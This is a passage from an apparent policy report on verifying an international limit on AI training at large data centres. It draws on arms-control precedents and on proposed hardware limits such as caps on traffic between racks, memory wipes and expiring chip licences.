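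The regulator also had authority over every plant in the sample and could order any of them to close. But a government that receives ten visits while its rival receives one can complain that the inspectorate is biased, or leave the treaty. An inspectorate that targets its visits should therefore probably keep a share of them random. Random visits would reach sites it wrongly trusts and provide an independent check on its judgement.

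### What a data-centre agreement would have to settle

Suppose that a foreign inspectorate and a host government are negotiating over a site with 100,000 H100s, which the operator has declared for inference. They would have to settle at least the following points:

| Question | Possible answer | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which racks? | All of them, with a list of the cables leaving each group | Halls used for military or intelligence work |
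| Which logs? | Each job's start, end and chips, copied to the inspectorate as it runs | Details of unreleased models |
| Which measurements? | Power and network traffic for each group of racks, and tests on chips that inspectors choose | Readings that reveal how much business the operator does |
| Which customer data stays hidden? | Names, questions and answers | Whether inspectors can trust totals without seeing samples |
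| What is an anomaly? | A missing reading, an unlisted cable or too many unexplained chip-hours | How many false alarms the operator has to accept |
| Who decides, and by when? | The inspectorate within hours, with a joint commission reviewing the decision later | Whether the suspicious job has to stop in the meantime |

The training limit can determine how many unexplained chip-hours the agreement tolerates. With the same assumptions as before, one H100 would take about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty sets that limit, the unexplained total for a year has to stay below 280,000 chip-hours at a site of any size. That is 0.03% of the year's total at this site, but about 3% at a site with 1,000 H100s, so the larger site would need far more exact records. This is a good reason to negotiate procedures for each facility, but not the underlying limit.

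Stricter thresholds also produce more false alarms. The site has 12,500 servers. If each were checked daily and one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, there would be 12 or 13 false alarms a day. The inspectorate couldn't send a team for each one, so the operator might have an hour to explain a minor anomaly from its records. Inspectors would visit only if the anomaly went unexplained or recurred.

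Every deadline in the agreement also gives a dishonest operator time to keep computing. An operator might have 48 hours to answer a serious question, and 100,000 H100s can perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. During two weeks of consultations, they can perform more than 10^26 FLOP. Administrative procedures often take longer than that. In a sample case from the Gujarat supplement, the regulator inspected a plant in September 2008 and did not order it to close until the following January.

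The agreement could require the operator to pause a disputed job until the dispute is resolved. Operators would object, since a false alarm could interrupt service to customers. Pausing only the affected chips would be easier to accept, and the inspectorate could pay compensation if its suspicion proved wrong.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to control AI, has led to a similar argument about who should decide. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how governments would make all computing visible but has almost no procedure for deciding which uses to forbid. In one episode, a dispute over a new training method goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other. A reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project says this was deliberate. The group had debated how much structure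 to include, and it thinks transparency with case-by-case decisions would still be much better than the present situation.

The reply is reasonable for questions that nobody can foresee, such as whether a new training method is too dangerous, but less convincing for routine disputes about how a group of chips was used last night. Heads of government would have too many of these to settle, and a large site could finish a forbidden training run before the leaders had arranged a call.

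### Fixed minimums or negotiated procedures

A fixed minimum, such as one visit a month to every site above a certain size, is hard to bargain away. Every country can see whether the inspectorate applied it equally, and a host that turns away a team has plainly broken a rule. But the minimum may be too low for a large site and a waste of effort at a small one. Inspections can also fall below the minimum without anyone breaking off relations. Many of the Gujarat plants received fewer inspections than the rules prescribed, although the regulator was inspecting factories in its own state and had no foreign government obstructing it.

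Agreed procedures can be updated as the chips and the business change, but they give the host more opportunities to delay or retreat. In 2003, for example, Iran accepted an IAEA rule that it would provide design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. The older rule had required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2007, Iran announced that it was returning to the older rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change an agreed arrangement alone, but it could not enforce this. In September 2009, Iran disclosed that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

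Negotiating site by site also favours powerful hosts. A large country can hold out for softer terms, and every other operator will then ask for the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by using common model agreements and by letting the OPCW itself decide how often it inspects Schedule 1 facilities.

A data-centre treaty could divide the rules in the same way. The treaty would set a minimum inspection frequency, the training limit and the formula for calculating a site's tolerance for unexplained chip-hours from its capacity. The facility agreement would cover the racks, instruments, confidentiality and other details that differ between sites. Until both sides had signed it, strict standard terms would apply, such as daily access for inspectors and a ban on all training. The operator would then have a reason to finish the talks quickly, because delay would cost it money.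 However, governments would know this when they negotiated the treaty, and those with the most data centres would probably press for mild standard terms.

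## Certifying a facility's change of use

A facility agreement describes a site as both sides found it when they signed. If the operator later changes the site's use, the racks, logs and measurements it lists may no longer be the right ones to check. A treaty could therefore require inspections whenever a site's use changes. The operator would give notice, inspectors would watch the conversion, and the inspectorate would certify the new use before it began. Governments have used versions of this procedure for chemical weapons plants, missile launchers and an Iranian enrichment plant. Conversions were hardest to reverse where the owner had to destroy specialised equipment. Most of a data centre's equipment serves both training and inference, so its operator could sensibly destroy much less.

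### Converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, required its members to destroy the plants where they had made chemical weapons. Some of these plants were already making ordinary products, and others could have been useful to civilian industry, so a country could ask to convert a plant instead. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a part of the convention's annex published by the OPCW, sets out the rules.

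The request had to justify the conversion, list the equipment and chemicals the plant would use, and explain how the country would avoid keeping the plant on standby for weapons production. OPCW inspectors had 90 days to visit and check the request, and the Director-General then recommended conditions. The Conference, in which every member state has a vote, made the decision. If any member objected, up to 90 days of consultations followed. After approval, the country and the OPCW had another 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, and conversion could not begin without one. These three stages could take 270 days for a contested request, not counting the wait for the Conference, which normally meets once a year.

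The main condition was that the country destroy all specialised equipment and remove every feature that distinguished the buildings from an ordinary chemical plant. Afterwards, the plant could not make, process or consume any chemical on Schedule 1 or 2. Highly toxic chemicals outside those schedules needed the Executive Council's permission.

Inspectors watched the conversion work, and the Director-General certified its completion. For the next ten years, inspectors could enter at any time, observe every area and activity, and take samples. The country also had to report on the plant every year. At the end of the ten years, the Executive Council would decide which checks to continue. By comparison, inspectors could visit a closed plant awaiting destruction at most four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice. Greater access to converted plants makes sense because a working factory has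 staff, deliveries and raw materials that could disguise a return to weapons production.

By the OPCW's count, 14 countries declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, most of them in Russia. The deadline for conversions was April 2003, so members later added a rule for countries that joined after it. Libya, which joined in 2004, wanted to make medicines at its former weapons plant in Rabta.

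The convention also allowed a country to turn a production plant temporarily into a plant for destroying weapons if it gave 150 days' notice. Inspectors could visit during the first 90 days, and the two sides had 60 more to agree on checks for the transition. Until they agreed, the country could not convert anything or remove a seal. Returning the plant to weapons production had to take at least as long as restarting a closed plant under maintenance. A data-centre treaty could similarly set a minimum time for switching each converted site back.

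The country gained little by delaying, because if it could not agree with the OPCW on how to verify a conversion, resident inspectors and instruments would monitor the work continuously.

### Conversions that Russia could not confirm

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also required thorough destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, a country had to dig up a missile silo to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. To stop counting a submarine's launch tubes, it had to remove them from the vessel.

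New START, signed in 2010, let each side use cheaper conversion methods, including ones it designed itself. The other side might get a demonstration but could not reject the method. A country could even disable some of a submarine's missile tubes and keep using the rest, after showing the other side a disabled tube and a working one.

The United States disabled four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. Crews removed the gas generators that eject a missile from its tube and bolted the covers shut, according to *New START controversies* (2018) by Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces. The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

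Russia objected that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States did not count four training silos. The Russian foreign ministry therefore counted the United States as 101 launchers and bombers over the treaty's limit (TASS, 2018). The following February, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that the United States had refused to discuss a verifiable way to rule out reconversion. He claimed that the converted systems could carry 1,286 extra warheads, according to MPR News' *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble* (2019).

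The State Department insisted that its procedures fully complied with the treaty, the Southeast Missourian reported in *Russia questions whether US complies on nukes*. According to Podvig, the United States argued that the treaty did not explicitly require irreversible conversions, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

Podvig first thought Russia probably had a point and the United States should pour concrete into the tubes. He became less sure after rereading the treaty's protocol, which listed removing a gas generator as one of several acceptable methods. He also understood that the protocol lacked more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of the old ones.

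In its analysis of New START, the State Department acknowledged that the silos had counted as training launchers under the 1991 treaty, but said they would no longer count because the United States neither intended nor used them for missile launches. A data-centre treaty would invite similar arguments over definitions if an operator could change a site's category by redescribing its work, for instance by calling reinforcement learning "model testing".

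The American argument about the tubes depended on continued inspections, which stopped in 2020. Russia stopped sending notifications about its own conversions on 28 February 2023, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). After the treaty expired, the US Air Force announced that it was ready to make all its B-52Hs nuclear-capable if ordered, including 30 that could carry only conventional weapons, as The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reported. Doing so would no longer break a treaty, but the announcement showed that the bomber conversions were reversible.

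New START let the converting country choose its own method, which was quick and cheap but left the other side unconvinced. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the decision to the other members, who took most of a year to make it. A data-centre treaty would need a faster way to reach a decision both sides accept, probably a test set in advance that a converted site has to pass.

### Fordow and the duty to report design changes

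Fordow, the enrichment plant that Iran disclosed in 2009, is a more recent example of a conversion that inspectors could watch closely but not make permanent. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to turn the plant into a research centre and, for 15 years, not to enrich uranium or keep nuclear material there.

Iran removed more than 1,600 of the site's roughly 2,700 centrifuges and kept 1,044 in one wing, in six linked groups called cascades. Two would make stable isotopes, non-radioactive atoms used in medicine and research. The other four stayed idle, with their supporting equipment in place. IAEA inspectors could visit daily on request.

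The United States left the deal in May 2018. On 5 November 2019, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, announced that the plant would begin feeding uranium gas into its centrifuges, and by 9 November it was enriching uranium again. The IAEA's checks let inspectors confirm the change at once, but daily access could not prevent it. Iran needed only four days to reverse the plant's change of use because the negotiators had let it keep the centrifuges on site.

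Under safeguards agreements based on INFCIRC/153, states must report relevant changes to a plant's design early enough for the IAEA to adjust its checks. Inspectors may compare the plant with its design information until it is decommissioned, which means the operator has removed or disabled its essential equipment. A plant that has stopped work and holds no nuclear material, but still has that equipment, counts as closed down, and these checks continue. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have accepted, inspectors can visit even a decommissioned site, normally with 24 hours' notice. A data centre that stopped training but kept all its equipment would at best count as closed down.

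Iran later failed to report a change of this kind at Fordow. During an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, the IAEA found that two cascades were connected in a way substantially different from what Iran had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. Inspectors could find the change because the pipes were visible and the uranium had left particles behind.

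### A procedure for a site with 100,000 chips

AI proposals mention conversion but seldom explain how it would work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors could make sure that particular data centres have become inference-only and cannot do pre-training. Scher and Thiergart would exclude facilities that cannot support a large training run, so inspectors could concentrate on the rest. Neither describes how a site would move from one category to the other.

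The procedure below is based on the precedents, but it is not an existing rule or a published proposal. It applies to a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, under a treaty that limits each model to 10^26 FLOP. All the periods and frequencies are illustrative.

| Step | From training to inference | From inference to a permitted training run | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days before work starts, with a list of equipment to remove | 30 days before work starts, naming the model, chips, dates and planned FLOP | 150 days for temporary conversion of a chemical plant |
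| Inventory | Inspectors tag every server and record the links between racks | Inspectors compare tags, links and seals with the last inventory | Initial inspection of a chemical plant |
| Equipment | The operator removes the fast links between racks, and inspectors seal the empty ports | Inspectors open the seals and record what the operator installs | Fordow's emptied wing |
| Test | Inspectors try to train a model and measure the speed | Inspectors check that meters and logs record a sample job correctly | New START's demonstrations |
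| Certificate | Valid until chips, links or seals change | Valid for a fixed number of chip-hours | Facility agreement for a converted chemical plant |
| Follow-up | Twice a week at first, then less often | Daily access during the run, then a full inspection when it ends | Ten years of access to a converted chemical plant |

A site moving from training to inference would stay under the stricter training rules until it was certified, so any delay by the operator would keep it under those rules for longer. If the two sides could not agree on a detail, inspectors would monitor the site continuously, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

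If two inspectors can check a server in three minutes, ten pairs could complete the first inventory of all 12,500 servers in about eight working days. Later visits could rely on random samples. If the operator had altered 1% of the servers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and one pair could check that many in two days. The samples would have to be larger under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 1% of this site's chips could reach that total within two weeks.

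The treaty would also have to define a successful test. Suppose it required a converted site to take at least a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, instead of 11.7 days. Removing the links would then have to slow training by a factor of about 31, from 50% utilisation to 1.6%. The inspectorate's engineers should run the test and be free to try any training method, because an operator demonstrating its own site would have little reason to find the fastest one.

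The seals would give inspectors more time. Suppose reinstalling the links between racks takes three weeks. An operator that broke the seals would then need nearly 33 days to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, with 21 days to reinstall the links and 11.7 to train. Weekly checks would reveal the broken seals with about 26 days left for analysis and a government response, compared with less than five at a site that can start training immediately. The real margin would be somewhat smaller, because the operator could start training on the racks it reconnected first.

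A broken seal stays broken, so these checks don't have to fall on random dates. Inspectors might come twice a week for the first month, weekly for the next five and every two weeks after that. This adds up to about 43 visits in the first year, more than double New START's yearly quota for a whole country. Any unexplained break would return the site to twice-weekly checks. Even with a perfect record, the intervals could not get much longer at this site, because a monthly check could leave only about three days to respond. Most of the visits would be unnecessary if the seals transmitted their condition electronically.

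The operator should not keep the removed links next door. Fordow's four-day restart is a good argument for selling them or storing them abroad. But network switches are much easier to buy than centrifuges. An operator could secretly order a second set, so inspectors would need seals and access to suppliers' records. The three-week estimate should therefore cover installation but not purchase.

In the other direction, the certificate could limit the training run. The site would take about six days to train a model that needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectorate might certify eight days, or 19.2 million chip-hours, to allow for interruptions. At 50% utilisation the operator could perform at most 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, well under the limit if the model is trained from scratch. DeepSeek's training went more slowly than the formula predicts. If training at the site also went more slowly than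 planned, the operator could apply for an extension while inspectors were still there.

After the run, the operator would remove the links again and the follow-up checks would restart at twice a week. This process might be tolerable for a company that trains a new model every few months, but not for one that wants to train every night.

### When only the software changes

The table assumes that the operator has something to remove. At a site that keeps its fast links and changes use only through software, inspectors could tag every machine and certify the layout, but they would have nothing to seal. The certificate would then record only what the operator intended to do.

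The chemical convention's main condition has no obvious equivalent here. A country could destroy a reactor for making nerve agents and still have a useful factory, but an operator that destroyed every component capable of training would be left with very little, because the same chips also run inference for customers. Chips that can only perform inference would solve this problem. Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development should begin early.

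Uranium enrichment and stable isotope production were harder to combine at Fordow than training and inference are in a data centre. TVEL, the Russian company helping Iran to produce the isotopes, suspended the project in December 2019, saying they could not be made in the same room where Iran was enriching uranium. Training and inference can share a room, a rack and even a chip without contaminating each other.

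Bombers are a closer comparison. Podvig thinks a bomber's conversion is never truly irreversible, since the main difference may be the socket that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft, and it is hard to verify that equipment is absent. He was less worried about bombers than about submarines because there were arguably other ways to confirm that an aircraft had moved to conventional missions. For a data centre that changes only its software, the other evidence would have to be records of what the chips computed.

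Frequent switching is a further obstacle. A site that switches every night and back every morning would always be in a notice period, even if each change required only one day's notice.

### Three ways to treat a site that does both

The simplest solution is to forbid mixed use. Each site would have a certificate for either training or inference, and an operator would have to go through the whole procedure to change it. Any training at an inference site would be a violation. The operator could no longer lend out idle machines at night, but it could recover some of the loss by finding inference work for those hours, such as serving customers in other time zones.

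A second option is to divide the site. The operator might use 80,000 chips for inference behind sealed, slow links and keep 20,000 in a separate hall for permitted training. Inspectors could then watch the training hall much more closely than the rest. Its 20,000 chips would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 11.7 days for the whole site, so weekly checks of that hall would leave ample time to respond. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, dividing the site would not help nearly enough, because the same chips would reach it in only 14 hours.

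New START's submarines were partitioned in this way, with working and disabled launch tubes side by side, and the parties disputed whether the disabled tubes would stay disabled. Inspectors would therefore need access to both halls, as the Chemical Weapons Convention gave them access to every part of a temporarily converted plant. They would also have to monitor the connection between the halls, because the inference chips could generate practice answers for reinforcement learning in the training hall. The treaty would have to count that computation towards the training run or limit the traffic between the halls.

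The third option is to authorise switching in advance, within agreed bounds. The certificate would specify how many chips may train, for how many hours a night, and the total computation allowed. About 9,600 H100s training for eight hours every night would take a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if they all trained one model. If the certificate allowed no more than this, the operator could switch without giving notice each time, and inspectors would only have to confirm that it had stayed within the bounds. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the maximum would fall to 96 chips, too few to be useful to an operator with 100,000. The total would also have to carry over from one year to the next, or the operator could resume training the same model in January.

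Authorised switching burdens the operator least, but at a site that keeps its fast links it also leaves inspectors the least to check physically. If the operator trained on 50,000 chips one night instead of 9,600, no seal would break. Inspectors would have to detect the change from the site's own records, so this option depends on how well they can verify those records. Until they can do so reliably, dividing the site looks like the better compromise where the training limit is high, and banning mixed use looks better where it is low. An operator that installed trustworthy recording equipment could then earn permission to switch more freely, starting with a few hundred chips and adding more as it built a track record.

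## Technical limits that slow or block a switch to training

If an operator can switch a large site to training in minutes, almost no schedule of visits will be frequent enough to catch it. If the switch took weeks, or if the site could train only very slowly, inspectors could come less often. To slow the switch or the training while the site keeps serving customers, engineers have proposed limiting the data that racks can exchange, erasing the racks' memory at regular intervals, or building chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

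A limit of this kind can lengthen the switching time, because the operator has to refit the site before it can train properly. It can also stretch the training itself. The operator will take the quicker route, so an inspectorate has to plan for the shorter of two times:

- with the limit in place: normal training time × slowdown
- after removing the limit: time needed to remove it + normal training time

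The table gives the first of these for a site with 100,000 H100s, under the same assumptions as before.

| Slowdown | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10 times | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100 times | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 117 days | 32 years |

If the technical limit is a software setting that an engineer can reverse in a minute, the operator will reverse it, and only the first row matters. If the technical limit slows training a hundredfold and takes three weeks to remove, as in the earlier example of reinstalling links between racks, inspectors would have 11.7 days under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, the operator would finish sooner by restoring the links first, and inspectors would have nearly 33 days.

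### Limiting the traffic between racks

A large training run uses many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes its own share of the data and produces a gradient, a list with one number for every weight that shows how to adjust it. The copies combine their gradients before the next step because otherwise they would become different models. When the copies serve customers instead, each can answer questions without information from the others.

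*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth that training and inference need for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, the model's gradient is 1.34 terabytes. A training server that sends and receives that much every ten seconds moves about 270 gigabytes per second. In inference, a token fits into two bytes, so a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second. By this estimate, training needs well over 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

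Racks in AI data centres usually connect to two networks. The back-end network carries gradients and other bulky data between racks, while the front-end network carries customers' questions and answers and is sometimes used to load a model. *AI 2040* proposes physically removing the back-end network. Some operators also use that network during inference to move the stored context of long conversations between racks, and they would have to rewrite their software to keep that data in one place.

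Removing one network is not enough to limit training if the other is fast. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a report by Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds prototypes for verifying AI workloads, puts rack-to-rack links in the most advanced data centres at 100 to 800 gigabits per second. A gradient of a trillion one-byte numbers would cross a single 400-gigabit link in 20 seconds. If inspectors capped the remaining network at 10 megabytes per second for each rack, the same gradient would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training would almost stop, but the rack would still have about seven times the bandwidth that inference needs in the DeepSeek example.

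Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the contrast on real chips, in a project that a MIRI researcher supervised. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, by a single 100-gigabit link and ran a monitoring program on each server to record the traffic. When the servers trained two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, traffic between them averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Answering text questions with a 70-billion-weight model produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Generating short videos produced less traffic than generating images, because the chips spend longer computing each video.

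Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second for this equipment. Image generation would just fit under the cap, but loading a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take about 39 hours. An agreement would therefore need a separate, faster way to load models, such as a server that inspectors trust to check the files before passing them on.

The two researchers also tried a published training method designed for slow connections. It reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor easily distinguished from inference.

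A setup of four older chips is very different from a commercial data centre, where inference itself may spread one model over dozens of chips. The monitor was also software running on machines that the operator would control, so a dishonest operator could falsify its readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge both problems and say that their software is not ready for real use. Readings from a separate device would be harder to falsify. They report that Amodo has built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to cap the traffic of a single tray, which holds a few of a rack's chips. They count this as further evidence that such limits are practical.

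*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, describes a design for a whole data centre. The operator would divide its chips into "pods", each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a pod is a rack of 72 chips. A device would cap each pod's traffic at 125 megabytes per second, and a router would send each customer request to a randomly chosen pod, so pods could not easily pass work to one another in a fixed order.

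Lucid bases the cap on its estimate of the heaviest plausible inference workload. Text would need at most 5 or 6 megabytes per second in each direction, including overheads, and an image-heavy workload would need 30 to 60. The cap is about twice what the heaviest of these workloads needs.

Memory would be a second obstacle to training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times Lucid's estimate for today's largest. Training stores extra numbers alongside each weight. Lucid cautiously assumes that these and the weight take up about eight bytes in total, or 480 terabytes for the model. A pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would have to be spread over about 36 pods, and the data for each training step would pass through the capped links many times. Lucid expects training to be at least 350 times slower, with central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

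Those numbers need independent testing. Lucid states that an AI research tool generated the analysis behind them and that nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so if an operator negotiated a cap ten times higher for video or images, the minimum slowdown would fall from 350 to 35 and inspectors would have to inspect more often.

### How much slowdown would remain

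A tight cap would almost certainly cripple ordinary pre-training of a very large model, but its effect on other kinds of training is disputed. The caps rely on a difference between training and other uses, and two developments weaken that difference.

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, as explained in the first section, so much of its traffic resembles that of a site serving customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that limits on traffic may not be effective against it. Lucid's estimates leave out reinforcement learning within a single pod.

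The other is low-communication training, such as the method in the MIRI project. Researchers develop it for legitimate reasons, such as training across several cities, and it keeps improving. A rough extrapolation from published runs suggests that a cap of 10 megabytes per second would make training a model with a trillion weights about ten times slower. Lucid's figure is 350 times, partly because it assumes a much larger model that does not fit into a pod. The published runs used smaller models and few copies, so the method may work less well at the scale of a frontier data centre, where nobody has published a test.

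How much this disagreement matters depends on the training limit. With a tenfold slowdown, 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so monthly visits would be enough. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, they would reach it in 1.2 days with a tenfold slowdown and 117 days with a thousandfold slowdown, so inspectors cannot choose a safe interval until someone establishes which figure is closer to the truth. Until then, they should probably plan for a tenfold slowdown, and assume no slowdown for reinforcement learning.

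A cap between racks also does not affect training inside one rack, but this gap is limited because a single rack is slow. With 72 chips as fast as H100s, it would need about 162 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 44 years to reach 10^26. Newer chips shorten these times. A treaty that forbids all training at a site would need another way to detect such small runs.

### Erasing the racks' memory

A cap slows the exchange of training results, but a rack could still accumulate them for months. Memory wipes at set intervals would prevent this. The operator would erase everything stored in a rack, including any half-trained weights, prove that it had done so, and reload only an approved model and the software to run it.

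The cap and the interval between wipes together limit how much data a rack can receive from outside before it has to start again. At 10 megabytes per second, the limit is 864 gigabytes with daily wipes, slightly less than the size of the trillion-number gradient above, and 36 gigabytes with hourly wipes. The rack could still train on its own between wipes, but it would have to send its results out through the same capped link before the next wipe.

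Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* sets out how an operator could prove to inspectors who do not trust its machines that it has erased a machine's memory. The inspectors send a short starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate a series of numbers that fills its memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer. Each number depends on earlier ones, so a machine that had used some of the space for other data could not recalculate the missing numbers in time.

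For this to work, recalculating a number has to take longer than a millisecond. A processor in Amodo's tests could carry out about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, so the company designed the series so that recalculating a number takes at least 65,536 steps. The simplest version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes of memory, because the machine calculates and discards some 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Amodo then divided the memory into smaller blocks and filled them in parallel. From tests on H200 hardware, it estimates that filling a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the tray's drives.

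Drives are far slower to fill. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive in about an hour and 35 minutes, averaging only about 170 megabytes per second against an advertised 4,000. Amodo calculated from this that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. Amodo did not wipe a whole rack, though some readers have taken the 24 hours as a measured time for one, with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped. Amodo thinks a stripped-down operating system could reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gibibyte.

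That may be hard on a system with drives, which keep part of their capacity in reserve where the computer cannot access it. With a reserve of 7%, an ordinary wipe of a 15-terabyte system would miss about a terabyte. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to erase it. The operator also has to overwrite the whole system at once, because data could otherwise survive in a part that had not yet been overwritten.

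The longer a wipe takes, the less often an operator could tolerate one. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a rack's working time, plus the time to reload the model. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%, and by the end of the week the rack could have received 6 terabytes through a cap of 10 megabytes per second. The drives therefore make wipes more time-consuming and less useful.

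Amodo plans to test writing to all the drives in parallel. Fifteen 1-terabyte drives would then take about as long as one, if the machine could generate the data fast enough. A more radical change would be to move permanent storage out of the racks and load approved models over a fast channel that inspectors control. The racks would then contain mainly the kind of memory that Amodo expects to erase in under an hour.

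### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would limit how much computing of any kind a chip can do. The manufacturer would build a counter and a digital lock into each chip, and the inspectorate would issue a signed code that permits a certain amount of computing. When the chip had used up that amount, it would stop or slow down until it received another code.

The renewal interval then becomes an inspection schedule that the chips enforce. Suppose that 100,000 H100s receive codes for seven days of work, and that the inspectorate issues new ones only after it has checked the past week's records. The site can perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in seven days, so it could not train a new model to 10^26 FLOP before the next check. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the codes would have to expire in less than 2.8 hours, so the checks would have to be automatic.

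A counter of this kind cannot distinguish training from inference, so the inspectorate would still need evidence of what the chips had done before it renewed their licences. The main advantage of licensing is that the operator loses if inspections stop. Under a weekly licence, a government that turned inspectors away would have idle data centres within seven days, whereas the United States and Russia kept their missiles when New START inspections ended in 2020.

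Governments may refuse licences for the same reason. A foreign inspectorate could shut down a country's AI services by withholding a code, and a failed connection might do so by accident. A grace period would make accidental shutdowns less likely. Two extra days at this site would allow another 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new model would still be below 10^26 FLOP. A grace period would not reassure a country that expected its rival to control the codes, so both sides would probably want a share in issuing them.

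Other proposals call for different hardware controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace interconnect limits to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but that an operator could not easily connect to other chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several more controls, including small added chips that monitor memory traffic, tamper-proof enclosures, and trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that can prove what software is running.

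Trusted execution environments are already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending the existing set of separate, incomplete tools of this kind and connecting it to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that an outside auditor could check a whole data centre. But researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several commercial trusted execution environments, and an operator always has that access. Expiring licences are less advanced, since no AI chip is known to enforce one on behalf of an inspectorate. Even if manufacturers added them soon, chips already installed would not be covered until operators replaced them.

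### What inspectors would still have to visit

These limits all depend on equipment that someone could alter, so they change what inspectors do on site more than they remove the need for visits.

| Limit | What inspectors check on site | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed back-end network | Seals on empty ports, cables against the agreed plan, spare network equipment | Feasible with existing equipment; effect on training untested at large scale |
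| Cap on remaining traffic | Whether every cable out of a rack passes through a limiter, and the limiter's seal and setting | Small prototypes |
| Memory wipes | An inventory of every drive and other device with memory | Tests on single machines and one drive |
| Expiring licences | Whether the chips are the registered ones and show no tampering | Proposal |

Lucid would have inspectors open and examine the machines at least once, at the start, to look for undeclared network components, especially wireless ones. After that, it would rely on cameras, purpose-built enclosures and random spot inspections. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would have about 1,390 racks. If a pair of inspectors needed ten minutes to check each rack's cables, seals and limiter, ten pairs could check the whole site in about three working days.

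How often inspectors have to return depends on how quickly the operator could undo each limit. If the operator has removed the back-end network and shipped the parts abroad, inspectors could check the seals every week or two, as in the certification example. An operator can disconnect a limiter faster than it can rebuild a network, so the limiter would have to send the inspectorate a continuous signal, and inspectors would visit within hours if the signal stopped. If the operator has only switched off the back-end network, it could resume training within minutes, and inspectors would have gained almost no time.

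## Checking recorded workloads between visits

If inspectors have a trustworthy record of what a data centre computed, they can find a forbidden training run weeks later and don't need to arrive while it is under way. The interval between checks then affects when they find the run much more than whether they find it.

Checking records can be much more effective than visits at detecting short runs. By the earlier calculation, inspectors who make 365 random visits a year have an 11% chance of being on site during a run that lasts 2.8 hours. If they checked a few thousand randomly chosen records twice a year, they could have a 95% chance of discovering the same run. This works only if the operator cannot alter the records or leave work out of them, and no commercial data centre is known to meet both conditions yet.

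### From a network tap to a rerun

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies the passing data or calculates a hash of it, which is a short number that changes completely if even one letter of the data changes. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, so an inspectorate can hold hashes of everything that crossed a cable without learning what it was. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to existing data centres, where a site connects to the outside world or between machines inside it.

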